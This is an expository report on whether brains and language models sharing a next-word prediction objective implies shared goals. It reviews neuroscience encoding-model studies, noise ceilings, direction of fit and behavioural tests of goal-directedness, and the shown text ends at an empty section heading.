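# Whether a shared prediction objective in brains and language models implies shared goals

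## Training objectives, representations and goals

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, given the words before it. Neuroscientists use the internal activity of such models to predict activity in the human language network, the set of frontal and temporal brain areas that respond selectively to language. The method works well enough that Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, call language models the best current models of that network. A common explanation for the match is that brains and language models learn by doing the same thing, predicting upcoming words. It is tempting to go further and conclude that two systems with one objective will also want the same things. Written out, the inference has three steps:

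1. Language models fit the language network.
2. They fit it because brains and language models both learn by predicting words.
3. Systems with the same objective have the same goals.

The claim that language models fit brain recordings and the claim that the brain predicts language need separate evidence. Brain recordings can support the first, but the second also needs a reason to prefer prediction over other explanations of the same fit. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist who co-wrote a 2021 comparison of 43 models with brain recordings, said only that the fit "very indirectly suggests" that the language system predicts what comes next (McGovern Institute, *Artificial intelligence sheds light on how the brain processes language*). In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) accept the fit but dispute this explanation. They argue that predicting words is one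 of many ways to discover useful features of language, and that those features explain the fit. If they are right, the fit does not support the claim about prediction.

Neither Kanwisher's remark nor Antonello and Huth's alternative is about goals. Step 3 sounds plausible in large part because "objective" is a synonym for "goal" in everyday English. In machine learning, the word refers to a number that training optimizes.

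### The next-word loss

A training objective is the quantity that a learning process reduces or increases by changing the system. For a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, that quantity is the next-word loss:

L = −Σ log p(word | preceding words)

The sum runs over the words of the training text (strictly over tokens, which can also be pieces of words or punctuation marks). At each position the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the word that actually appears. In Antonello and Huth's example, a good model gives "never" a high probability after "Better late than". With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 for the right word gives a loss of 0.105 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Researchers often quote perplexity instead,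 which is the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among 20 words.

Training lowers L by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make the observed words more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), illustrate this with the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. After training on "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", a model gives "way" a higher probability than before. They add that chatbots usually go through a second phase, in which people or other AI systems rate responses and further training makes highly rated responses more likely. Because this phase has a different objective, a finished chatbot is a poor example of a system that learned from word prediction alone.

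Engineers know a language model's training objective because they specified it, but any claim about the brain's objective is a hypothesis about what would explain its activity and behaviour.

### What a trained system represents

A representation is a pattern of internal activity that encodes information about a system's input. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, each layer produces a list of 768 numbers for a word in its context, and the list changes from layer to layer.

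The training objective does not specify what a model's internal activity will encode. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a model that Li and colleagues trained on nothing but lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to classify each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Although the model was trained only to predict moves, it had come to encode the board, presumably because the state of the board determines which moves are legal.

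A representation can be richer than the objective that produced it and still not be a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but that this leaves open whether they have desires, because nearly every theory of desire also requires dispositions to act. They cite the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This report's working definition of a goal is close to his: a state that a system acts to bring about across varied circumstances. "Wanting" here means having such a goal and implies nothing about consciousness.

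### Direction of fit

Philosophers often separate beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. The standard illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's, retold by Thompson (1998) in *Intention*. A man fills his basket from a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what the basket contains. If a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects his basket. A belief, like the detective's list, should change to match the world, whereas a desire, like the shopper's list, moves an agent to change the world.

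Prediction seems to be like belief, which is supposed to fit the world, rather than like desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups expecting with believing and suspecting, and separates them from desiring, wishing and hoping. Next-word training has the same direction of fit as belief, because when the model's probabilities don't match the text, gradient descent changes the model, not the text.

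The metaphor is harder to turn into a definition. According to *A State of Besire* (2021), Michael Smith proposes that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when its holder perceives that it isn't, while a desire for it to be so tends to persist. A hungry man who sees an empty plate stops believing that there is food on it but still wants some. However, stubborn people keep beliefs despite plain evidence against them, and some desires fade as soon as they seem impossible to satisfy. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject the approach as an account of what beliefs and desires are. It can still serve as a rough guide to which kind of evidence bears on which kind of state.

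Active inference, the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce a single measure of prediction error, poses a more radical challenge. Some of its proponents hold that the brain needs no separate desires. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, defend the distinction between beliefs and desires. They apply it even to states well below conscious thought, such as patterns of activity in sensory systems, so it can be used for a system whose inner life, if any, is unknown.

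### Behaviour that would count as evidence of a goal

An observer can start with the behaviour of such a system. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure two signs. Persistence is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, as a homing torpedo does after a passing pod of whales draws it aside. Plasticity is the ability to find the goal from different starting points. They score persistence by how much more likely the system is than a random mover to head towards the goal, and plasticity by comparing the system's path with a perfectly direct one. Both signs come in degrees, and Lee and McShea set no threshold above which a system counts as having a goal. Leaving out a threshold is sensible, because a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom from wherever it starts.

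Experiments on animals provide a sharper test of whether an action depends on the value of its outcome. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before the test, the experimenters let them drink freely for 45 minutes, on one day the flavour they had worked for and on another day a different one. The lever delivered nothing during the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had earned, whereas habitual pressing would not have fallen. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion test in which experimenters give the reward whether or not the animal acts. An animal that tracks the link between action and outcome then acts less. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the experimenter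 fails to make the outcome less valuable, a goal-directed action will look like a habit.

Similar tests work on a language model that can act. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves in that maze went towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without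 the key (71.4% against 75.5%).

The agent's pursuit of the goal square has the persistence and flexibility that Lee and McShea describe, while its pull towards the key looks more like a habit. But Arghal and colleagues had assigned the goal in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a language model can pursue an assigned goal, not whether word prediction gives a model goals of its own. They also explain why behaviour alone is inconclusive evidence of a system's goals. A system may fail because it lacks the ability, and a system with a bad goal may behave well while doing so serves that goal. They therefore also probed the model's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the maze and some of the model's planned moves.

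Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching. This is a good objection to flat claims that a system "has a goal", but a weaker one to comparisons between goals. If two candidate goals would lead to different actions in some situation, an experimenter can create that situation and see which action the system takes, as was done on a small scale with the useless key.

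### Two corpora, one objective

A training objective by itself determines little about what a predictor will output. For example, two predictors could be trained with the same objective, one on corpus A and the other on corpus B. Both corpora contain the phrase "When asked for aid, I". In corpus A, the next word is "help" 90% of the time and "refuse" 10% of the time. In corpus B, the shares are reversed.

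If a predictor gives "help" the probability q, its average loss at this point in corpus A is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q). The derivative is zero at q = 0.9, so the best predictor reproduces the proportions in the text, with a loss of 0.325 nats. For corpus B, the same calculation gives q = 0.1 and the same minimum loss.

| Probability given to "help" | Loss on corpus A (nats) | Loss on corpus B (nats) |
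|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 2.083 |
| 0.1 | 2.083 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 4.146 |

The two best predictors had the same objective and did equally well at it. If each continues the phrase with its most likely word, one produces "help" and the other "refuse". This difference comes entirely from the text. In the last row, a predictor that assigns "help" a higher probability than its frequency in corpus A scores worse on that corpus. The loss measures how accurately a model predicts the text, whatever its content, so making the predictions kinder than the text does not reduce the loss.

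The example does not show that either predictor has a goal, since writing "help" is different from giving aid. To attribute the goal of giving aid to a system, an observer would want to see it provide aid by different means, resume after an interruption and stop once the need had gone. A low loss also cannot establish that the predictors share the goal of predicting accurately. A lookup table with two entries, 0.9 and 0.1, reaches the same 0.325 nats on corpus A, and it does not act to bring anything about. A system with the goal of low prediction error would act to achieve it, for instance by steering a conversation towards text that is easy to predict, and an experimenter could test for this.

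The calculation concerns only what one formula rewards, so its conclusion is narrower than the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

### How an encoding model works

The evidence that language models fit the language network comes from encoding models. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) describes an encoding model as having two parts. A feature extractor, usually a language model that has already been trained, turns the words into lists of numbers, and a linear readout maps those numbers onto brain responses to the same words.

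Antonello and Huth's procedure is typical. Five people listened to about five hours of podcast stories in a scanner that recorded functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a measure of blood oxygen. The scanner took a reading every two seconds from each of roughly 90,000 voxels per person, which are cubes of tissue 2.6 millimetres across. The researchers ran transcripts of the stories through the language models and took the internal activity from a given layer. Because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity by several seconds, they fitted a regression for each voxel that predicts its response from the model's activity 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier. With GPT-2 Small's 768 numbers and four delays, each voxel has 3,072 weights, fitted to 9,189 data points. A regression with so many weights can easily fit noise, so Antonello and Huth used ridge regression, which penalises large weights,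 and tested the result on a story they had not used for fitting. Neural fit is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on such held-out data.

According to *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), a good score shows only that information relevant to the brain's response is linearly accessible in the model's representation. The score alone does not identify which components carry that information. This finding concerns representations, and the listeners had no task except to pay attention, so their recordings contain nothing like the tests of goals described above.

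Researchers usually report the score as a share of the explainable variance, because part of every recording is noise that no model could predict. The same person hearing the same story twice produces somewhat different responses. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, start from the usual assumption that each recording is a repeatable signal plus independent noise. For an average over n hearings, the highest correlation that any model can reach, the noise ceiling, is then

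ceiling = √( signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n) )

Suppose the story accounts for 20% of the variance in a voxel's response to a single hearing. Averaging the responses to five hearings cuts the noise variance to a fifth, so the story accounts for about 56% of the variance in the averaged response. This is the explainable variance, and its square root, about 0.75, is the ceiling on a model's correlation with the averaged response. An encoding model whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with that response accounts for 36% of its total variance and about 65% of the explainable part.

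Correlation and explained variance are easy to confuse. *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a model that predicts brain responses to films, divides its correlation by the noise ceiling, gets 0.54, and describes this as 54% of explainable variance. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the figure should be nearer 30%.

The ceiling is itself an estimate. Maier and colleagues analysed four common estimators and found that existing methods put the ceiling too low, each in different settings. One source of error matters especially in language studies, which often play a story once to each of several people and treat the people as repetitions. Because brains differ in anatomy and organisation, activity that is perfectly repeatable in one person can then pass for noise. The reported score is a fraction of the ceiling, so a ceiling that is too low makes the model look better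 than it is.

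## Forty-three language models compared with the language network

When a single language model fits the language network, the reason could be its size, its architecture or the text it learned from. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with the same brain recordings to find out which properties matter. Skill at predicting the next word stood out as the property linked to a better fit, and the paper is the best-known evidence that brains and language models share an objective.

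### The 2021 comparison

The simplest models were static word vectors such as GloVe, which assign a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. The others were contextual, so their numbers for a word depend on the words around it. These included recurrent networks, which process a text in order and keep a running summary, and transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Some transformers, including the GPT family, were trained to predict the next word. Others, including BERT, were trained to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it.

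The recordings came from three earlier experiments. In the first, people read short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner. In the second, people read separate sentences word by word while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. In the third, people in a scanner listened to stories of about five minutes. A separate task located each person's language network by comparing reading sentences with reading strings of non-words. For every model and dataset, Schrimpf and colleagues fitted a linear encoding model and reported the best layer's score as a fraction of the noise ceiling.

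GPT2-xl, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small with about 1.5 billion parameters, did best overall. It came close to 100% of the ceiling on the passages and the sentences, but reached only 32% on the stories. The often-repeated figure of "nearly 100% of explainable variance" applies to only two of the three datasets. The ceilings were also low, at correlations of 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A model that reaches the ceiling on the passages has a correlation of about 0.32 with the recordings, so it explains about a tenth of their variance. On the stories, GPT2-xl's correlation was about 0.06 (32% of 0.20), which explains less than half a per cent of the variance.

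To measure next-word skill, Schrimpf and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear readout on its last layer to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. Models that did this better also had higher neural fit, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the datasets. For the sentences alone, the correlation was positive but not statistically significant. Squaring 0.44 gives 0.19, so next-word skill accounts for about a fifth of the variation in fit between models. Next-word skill also correlated at 0.67 with how well a model's activity predicted the reading times of 180 people.

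Schrimpf and colleagues also tested whether other language skills correlated with neural fit, as prediction did. They used GLUE, a collection of tests that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on GLUE did not correlate with neural fit. They concluded that optimising for prediction "may be a critical shared objective of biological and artificial neural networks".

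Schrimpf and colleagues also scored the models before training, and the result fits this conclusion badly. With random weights, GPT2-xl still averaged about 51% of the ceiling, and across models the untrained scores correlated at 0.74 with the trained ones. They took this as a sign that architecture matters, and suggested that evolution may have given the human cortex a similar head start. But a network with random weights has not learned from any objective, so shared training does not explain its fit.

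The comparison was also observational, because it used 43 existing models that differed in size, architecture and training text all at once. Schrimpf and colleagues recognised that retraining many models from scratch on different tasks would be a better test, but considered it too expensive.

### A correlation with German translation

Antonello and Huth repeated the analysis on a broader collection of 97 representations, taken from static word vectors, the layers of several language models, systems that label parts of speech or names, and two translation systems. For each representation, they measured neural fit in their five podcast listeners and how well a linear regression could extract the next word. The two measures correlated at 0.847, much more strongly than in the 2021 study.

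They then tested their rival explanation, that generally useful features of language account for the fit. To measure how generally useful each representation is, they compressed the information relevant to it into 20 numbers per word and tested how well those numbers could reconstruct the other representations. Using the same number for every representation kept large ones from scoring higher just because of their size. This general transfer correlated with neural fit at 0.864, statistically indistinguishable from 0.847. The evidence is therefore equally good for the hypothesis that the brain builds general-purpose features of language.

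Antonello and Huth's last measure was deliberately implausible as a goal for the brain. They scored each representation on how well it transferred to the internal activity of a system that translates English into German, and this score correlated with neural fit at 0.780. If such a correlation revealed the brain's objective, people would listen to English in order to translate it into German, but none of the five listeners spoke German fluently. The sensible explanation is a common cause, which is that a representation rich in information about language will help to predict the next word, to translate and to model brain activity.

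The absence of a correlation with GLUE doesn't justify the original inference. GLUE was a reasonable control, but it covers a handful of tasks, and ruling those out still leaves candidates other than next-word prediction.

Antonello and Huth also compared layers within individual models. Across the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, activity changes gradually from being close to the input words to being close to a prediction. If brain activity encodes predictions of the next word, the last layer should be especially good at modelling it. The next word became easier to extract through almost all the layers, but neural fit peaked between 60% and 80% of the way through GPT-2 Small and a larger model from the same family, then fell steeply.

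An average over the whole cortex could hide a small region that does encode predictions. For each voxel, Antonello and Huth therefore fitted one encoding model with layer 9, the best-fitting layer, one with layer 12, the last, and one with both. The variance that only layer 12 explains is then

unique variance of layer 12 = R²(layers 9 and 12) − R²(layer 9)

where R² is the share of variance explained in held-out recordings. If part of the brain encoded something that layer 12 has and layer 9 lacks, this difference would be positive there. Layer 12 added nothing significant anywhere in the cortex, although layer 9 did explain some variance that layer 12 could not. The average for layer 12 was even slightly negative, because the superfluous features made the regression a little worse.

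This is good evidence that the brain activity visible to fMRI resembles a model's intermediate features more than its final predictions. It is weaker evidence about the brain's training objective. Next-word training shaped both layer 9 and layer 12 of GPT-2 Small, because gradient descent adjusted all the layers to lower the same loss. A brain that had learned by predicting words could also have many intermediate features. Antonello and Huth find a version of this reply plausible, but they object that it leaves no clear test of predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors. If next-word measurements don't count against the theory, its defenders should specify which measurements would.

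They write that none of their results is evidence against predictive coding, and that fMRI may be too coarse to detect its effects. They claim only that encoding models do not currently support the theory, because the same results would probably appear even if the brain did no predictive coding. They raise the same doubt about reports that brain activity anticipates a word before its onset.

Two other studies use different methods to separate next-word prediction from neural fit. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) modelled the brain activity of people listening to a story in Mandarin, English or French. Surprisal, a model's loss on a single word, did not track how neural fit rose and fell across layers. Contextual representations also did not consistently fit brain activity better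 than static ones. Yang and colleagues think the fit reflects a structure that stays stable across layers, and doubt that it reveals shared computations.

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to hold next-word skill constant. They used three small GPT-2 models and brain recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Scrambling a model's input keeps the individual words but damages both next-word prediction and anything that depends on word order. Merlin and Toneva measured how much scrambling reduced an ordinary model's neural fit, then did the same for a model they had trained further on other parts of the chapter until scrambling hurt its next-word skill by the same amount. Since the loss of next-word skill was equal, any difference between the two drops in neural fit should have another source. The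 drops differed in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, and they suspect that the difference comes from information spread over several words, such as syntax.

The subtraction works only if neural fit rises linearly with a model's skill at predicting the next word. To support this assumption, they cite the 2021 study and a correlation of 0.61 in their own data. They add that their method controls for how well a model predicts when tested, so it cannot show how much the training objective matters.

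### Neighbouring sentences in training and test data

These studies differ on what the link between a model's skill at next-word prediction and its fit to neural data means. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the three datasets from the 2021 study to test whether the link was there. Idan Blank co-wrote both papers.

In their 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues divided the data for fitting and testing with shuffled splits, which assign individual samples to the two sets at random. In the passage experiment, sentences followed one another every eight seconds, so the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage could be used for fitting and the third for testing. Brain recordings drift slowly, and those made close together resemble each other for reasons that can have little to do with language. A regression can then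 predict the response to the third sentence just by matching it to its neighbours. Contiguous splits avoid this problem by holding out whole passages, sentences or stories.

To test how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no words. It gives every sample its own label and blurs the labels so that each sample resembles only others from the same passage. With shuffled splits, this baseline predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-xl or better in all three datasets. With contiguous splits, it scored zero by design, while GPT2-xl's score fell but stayed above zero.

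The choice of split also changed which layers of a model best matched the brain. In the passage data, GPT2-xl's early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, but its middle layers did best with contiguous ones. The contiguous result agrees with Antonello and Huth, who held out whole stories.

Hadidi and colleagues then tested whether next-word skill correlated with neural fit in 36 of the original models, using the next-word scores published in the 2021 study. With contiguous splits, the correlation was significant in every dataset when the two static word-vector models were included, but in none when they were removed, leaving 34 contextual models. The correlation had come from the gap between the two kinds of model. Static vectors predict the next word poorly because they ignore context, and they also fit the brain less well.

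Because the results are not significant, the three datasets no longer support the original claim. They also do not prove that no relationship exists, particularly since two of the datasets have only five participants each.

Even with proper splits, GPT2-xl predicted brain activity to some degree, and Hadidi and colleagues asked how much of this a few simple features could explain. They used word rate (the number of words in a sample), the position of a word or sentence in its sequence and, for the passages, GloVe vectors as well. The share of GPT2-xl's fit that the simple features account for is

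share = 1 − [R²(simple features and GPT2-xl) − R²(simple features)] / R²(GPT2-xl)

Suppose, to invent an example, that GPT2-xl explains 5% of the variance in some recordings, the simple features explain 4.5%, and both together explain 5.2%. GPT2-xl then adds 0.7 percentage points to what the simple features explain. That is 14% of its own 5%, so the simple features account for the other 86%. The real results were similar in size, and the table lists them next to those for the wordless baseline.

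| Dataset | Share of GPT2-xl's fit explained by the wordless baseline (shuffled splits) | Share explained by simple features (contiguous splits) | Where GPT2-xl adds significantly to the simple features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | over 80% | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels |
| Sentences | over 50% | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | none of 60 brain regions |

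For untrained GPT2-xl, position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of the fit in each dataset. This largely explains why untrained networks did surprisingly well, without assuming that the transformer architecture performs brain-like computation.

The figures for trained models are harder to interpret. In the sentence experiment, activity at many electrodes climbs from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. A feature that merely counts words will track that climb, so it may be predicting activity that comes from real language processing. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also warn that large models can overfit small datasets, which puts GPT2-xl at a disadvantage against simple features, and that the share becomes unstable when a model explains almost nothing, as in the stories.

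They limit their conclusion to these three datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had used shuffled splits. They recommend checking other reported links in the same way, such as the one between neural fit and the world knowledge that models show after instruction tuning. They describe the wider evidence on next-word skill and neural fit as somewhat mixed, "though leaning positive", because studies with larger samples and longer, more natural stories often find a correlation. The correlation may well be real in better data, but the German translation result would still be a reason not to infer an objective from it.

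Schrimpf and colleagues have corrected a different mistake, in a note accompanying their code. They had given the models the paragraphs on each topic in a fixed order, but the participants had seen them in random order. They report that scores with the corrected context correlate very closely with the original ones and that their results stand. The note doesn't cover shuffled splits, but Schrimpf has since used a stricter test, which holds out entire topics from the passage data, in a 2025 paper of which he is a senior author. That paper cites an earlier preprint by Hadidi's team.

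### Neural fit over the course of training

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reports that holding out whole topics halves trained models' raw score on the passages. Current models also fall short of the noise ceiling across the paper's five brain datasets, so the claim that language models already explain nearly everything explainable no longer holds on this stricter test.

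Finished models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following individual models as they learned. They used eight models from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text for about 300 billion tokens each, whose developers published copies saved during training. The eight ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers scored each one at 34 points during training.

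Neural fit stayed near its untrained level for the first 128 million tokens. It then rose sharply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined. Next-word loss and neural fit improved together up to about 2 billion tokens. After that the correlation weakened, although the models kept getting better at prediction.

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that models diverge from the brain once they predict text better than people do. They took the human level of performance from earlier work, so the point at which models pass it is approximate. Their explanation also fits the timing poorly, because large and small models reached their plateau after a similar amount of text, whereas a large model should overtake people sooner than a small one, which may never do so. The correlation may have faded partly because a score that has stopped changing can't correlate strongly with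 anything.

The rise in neural fit followed grammatical ability most closely. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared neural fit with two benchmarks of formal competence, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and six benchmarks of world knowledge and reasoning. Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, about when neural fit did, while knowledge and reasoning kept improving. This suggests that next-word training improves neural fit for as long as the model is learning the structure of language. Much of what the model learns afterwards lowers its loss without making it more similar to the language network.

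The same study complicates the idea that bigger models are more brain-like. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that larger models fit better, but a larger model also gives the regression more numbers, or features, to work with. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 128 language-responsive units from every model, and with the number of features equal, size no longer reliably predicted neural fit. The overfitting that Hadidi and colleagues warn about biases the comparison the other way, against larger models. A comparison of neural fit across model sizes means little unless it controls for the number of features.

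### Models trained to fit the brain badly

All these results are correlations of one kind or another. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed neural fit directly, by training models to have less of it while keeping their ability to model language. They started from BERT, GPT-2 Small and a version of Meta's Llama with a billion parameters, and trained each further with the loss

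L = 0.1 · L(language) + 10 · L(brain)

The first term is the usual loss for predicting words. The second measures how well an added output head predicts a person's fMRI responses from the model's activity. The head learns to predict these responses, but the training procedure reverses the gradient between the head and the rest of the model. The rest of the model therefore changes to make the head's predictions worse, and its representation loses information that would help predict the responses. A control model went through the same training with the brain scans in scrambled order, so there was no real link between scans and text to remove.

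For BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings, the procedure significantly reduced neural fit without significantly changing language modelling in only six of the eight participants. Merlin and Toneva used just the models for those six in the comparison that followed.

Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, word meaning, discourse and other aspects of language. The brain-misaligned models did worse than the controls overall. The difference was significant for the BERT and Llama models. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with one set of recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the other, where the training had reduced neural fit less. They also trained models to fit the brain more closely, and these outperformed the controls in every setting but did not always beat the original model.

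Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. This is a strong reading, because brain responses to a story carry information about its grammar and meaning, so a procedure that removes whatever predicts those responses will also remove some grammar and meaning. The same linguistic information could explain both the fit to brain data and the test scores, much as Antonello and Huth proposed for next-word skill and translation.

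The misaligned models and their controls predicted words in held-out text about equally well, but they differed in how well they fitted the brain and in what they encoded about language. This separation was artificial, since the misaligned models had a second objective that pushed them away from the brain, but it shows that models can score similarly on the prediction objective and still have different representations.

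### From neural fit back to an objective

When Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits, transformers trained to predict the next word did not consistently fit the brain better than those trained to fill in gaps. Both kinds predict words, so this result doesn't count against prediction in general. But a gap-filling model sees the words after the gap, so its training never required it to anticipate upcoming words from earlier ones alone. If it fits the language network just as well, the fit cannot be evidence that the language network learned by anticipating upcoming words.

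Neural fit is still evidence about representations, and careful studies with long recordings show that models share information with the language network beyond word counts and sentence positions. To infer a shared objective from this, one would have to show that other objectives do not lead to the same information. One could start with the controlled experiment that Schrimpf and colleagues thought too expensive, which would vary only the training objective and keep the architecture and training text the same. If models trained on next-word prediction fit the brain clearly better than the others, the second step of the argument, that models fit the brain because both learn by predicting words, would be considerably more plausible.

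An objective shared with the language network would still concern a rather specialised part of the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that people whose brain damage is confined to the language areas lose their linguistic abilities but can still do mathematics, reason and understand what other people are thinking. The shared objective would therefore not necessarily be an objective of the whole brain, let alone a goal of the person.

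## Brain activity that seems to anticipate the next word

A language model's good fit to brain activity doesn't show that the brain predicts anything. A more direct test is to look for traces of a word in brain activity before the person hears it. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) reported such traces and is probably the most influential evidence that listeners predict upcoming words.

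### Nine listeners and a podcast

Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast without being asked to predict anything. A total of 1,339 electrodes on or in their brains recorded their brain activity. This method, called electrocorticography, can track much faster changes than fMRI can.

A separate group of 50 people tried to guess each of the transcript's 5,113 words from the words before it. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". Their success rate on each word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 assigned to it. People can clearly predict many words when they try, and the recordings were used to test whether the brain also does this unprompted.

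Goldstein and colleagues represented each word by its static GloVe vector, because a contextual vector already contains information about earlier words. They fitted a separate encoding model for each electrode at each time point, from well before the word began to well after. On average across the 160 electrodes that responded reliably to words, the models predicted brain activity from the vector better than chance starting 800 milliseconds before the word began. The fit before onset was stronger for predictable words, as one would expect if the brain had already activated some representation of them.

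They also examined the words that GPT-2 guessed wrongly. In one example, GPT-2 continues "our story begins deep in the" with "ocean", but the next word is "rainforest". For such words, brain activity before the word began matched GPT-2's wrong guess, and activity afterward matched the word that participants heard.

Goldstein and colleagues concluded from these results and others that brains and language models both continuously predict the next word before it arrives, compare the prediction with the actual word to register surprise, and represent words in a way that depends on context. The claim about prediction before word onset was the new one, and later work disputes it.

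### Why "Holmes" predicts the response to "Sherlock"

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, argue that the regression could produce the same results even if the brain predicted nothing, because neighbouring words depend on each other. For example, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a regression given the vector for "Holmes" can learn which word usually came just before. Half a second before "Holmes" begins, the listener's brain is responding to "Sherlock". The vector for "Holmes" therefore predicts that response even if the brain does not yet represent "Holmes".

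In the simplest case, each vector is a single number and the brain responds only to the word it is hearing. The expected correlation is then a product:

correlation of a word's vector with the response to the preceding word = ρ × r

Here ρ is the correlation between the vectors of neighbouring words, and r is the correlation between a word's vector and the brain's response to that word. The invented values ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.2 give a product of 0.06, which is small but would be statistically significant in a long enough recording.

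The same reasoning explains why predictable words show a stronger effect. By Bayes' rule,

p(Holmes | Sherlock before it) / p(Holmes) = p(Sherlock | Holmes after it) / p(Sherlock)

If "Sherlock" makes "Holmes" 500 times more likely than usual to come next, then "Holmes" makes "Sherlock" 500 times more likely than usual to have been the word before it. So a word that is easy to predict from its context tends to be informative about that context, and its vector will better predict earlier brain activity.

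### Two systems that cannot predict

To test this explanation, Schönmann and colleagues first repeated the original analysis on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from three people who had each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. All three people showed both signs of prediction. Word vectors predicted brain activity before a word's onset, and did so 17%, 25% and 46% better for predictable words. Even arbitrary vectors, random lists of numbers that only identify the word, predicted activity before onset.

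The researchers then replaced the brain recordings with data from systems that contain the words but cannot anticipate them. In one version, the regression predicted the vectors of earlier words from the vector of the current word. In another, it predicted the sound of the speech, measured as overall loudness and energy in eight frequency bands. Both signs of prediction appeared in both versions. These signs can therefore arise without prediction, since an audio recording of "Sherlock" does not anticipate "Holmes".

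In a second MEG dataset, 27 participants heard computer-generated speech that the experimenters had manipulated to weaken the acoustic links between neighbouring words. The advantage for predictable words disappeared from the sound and was also missing from the brain recordings. Schönmann and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but they note that this dataset had less than a tenth as much data per person as the first, which might also have hidden a real effect.

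One of the paper's reviewers asked whether prediction is anything more than picking up on dependencies between words. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a spectrogram of the speech contains the same dependencies but generates no predictions. A listener may well use these dependencies to predict, but the encoding analysis cannot show whether the listener or the regression is using them.

### Removing the dependencies from the vectors

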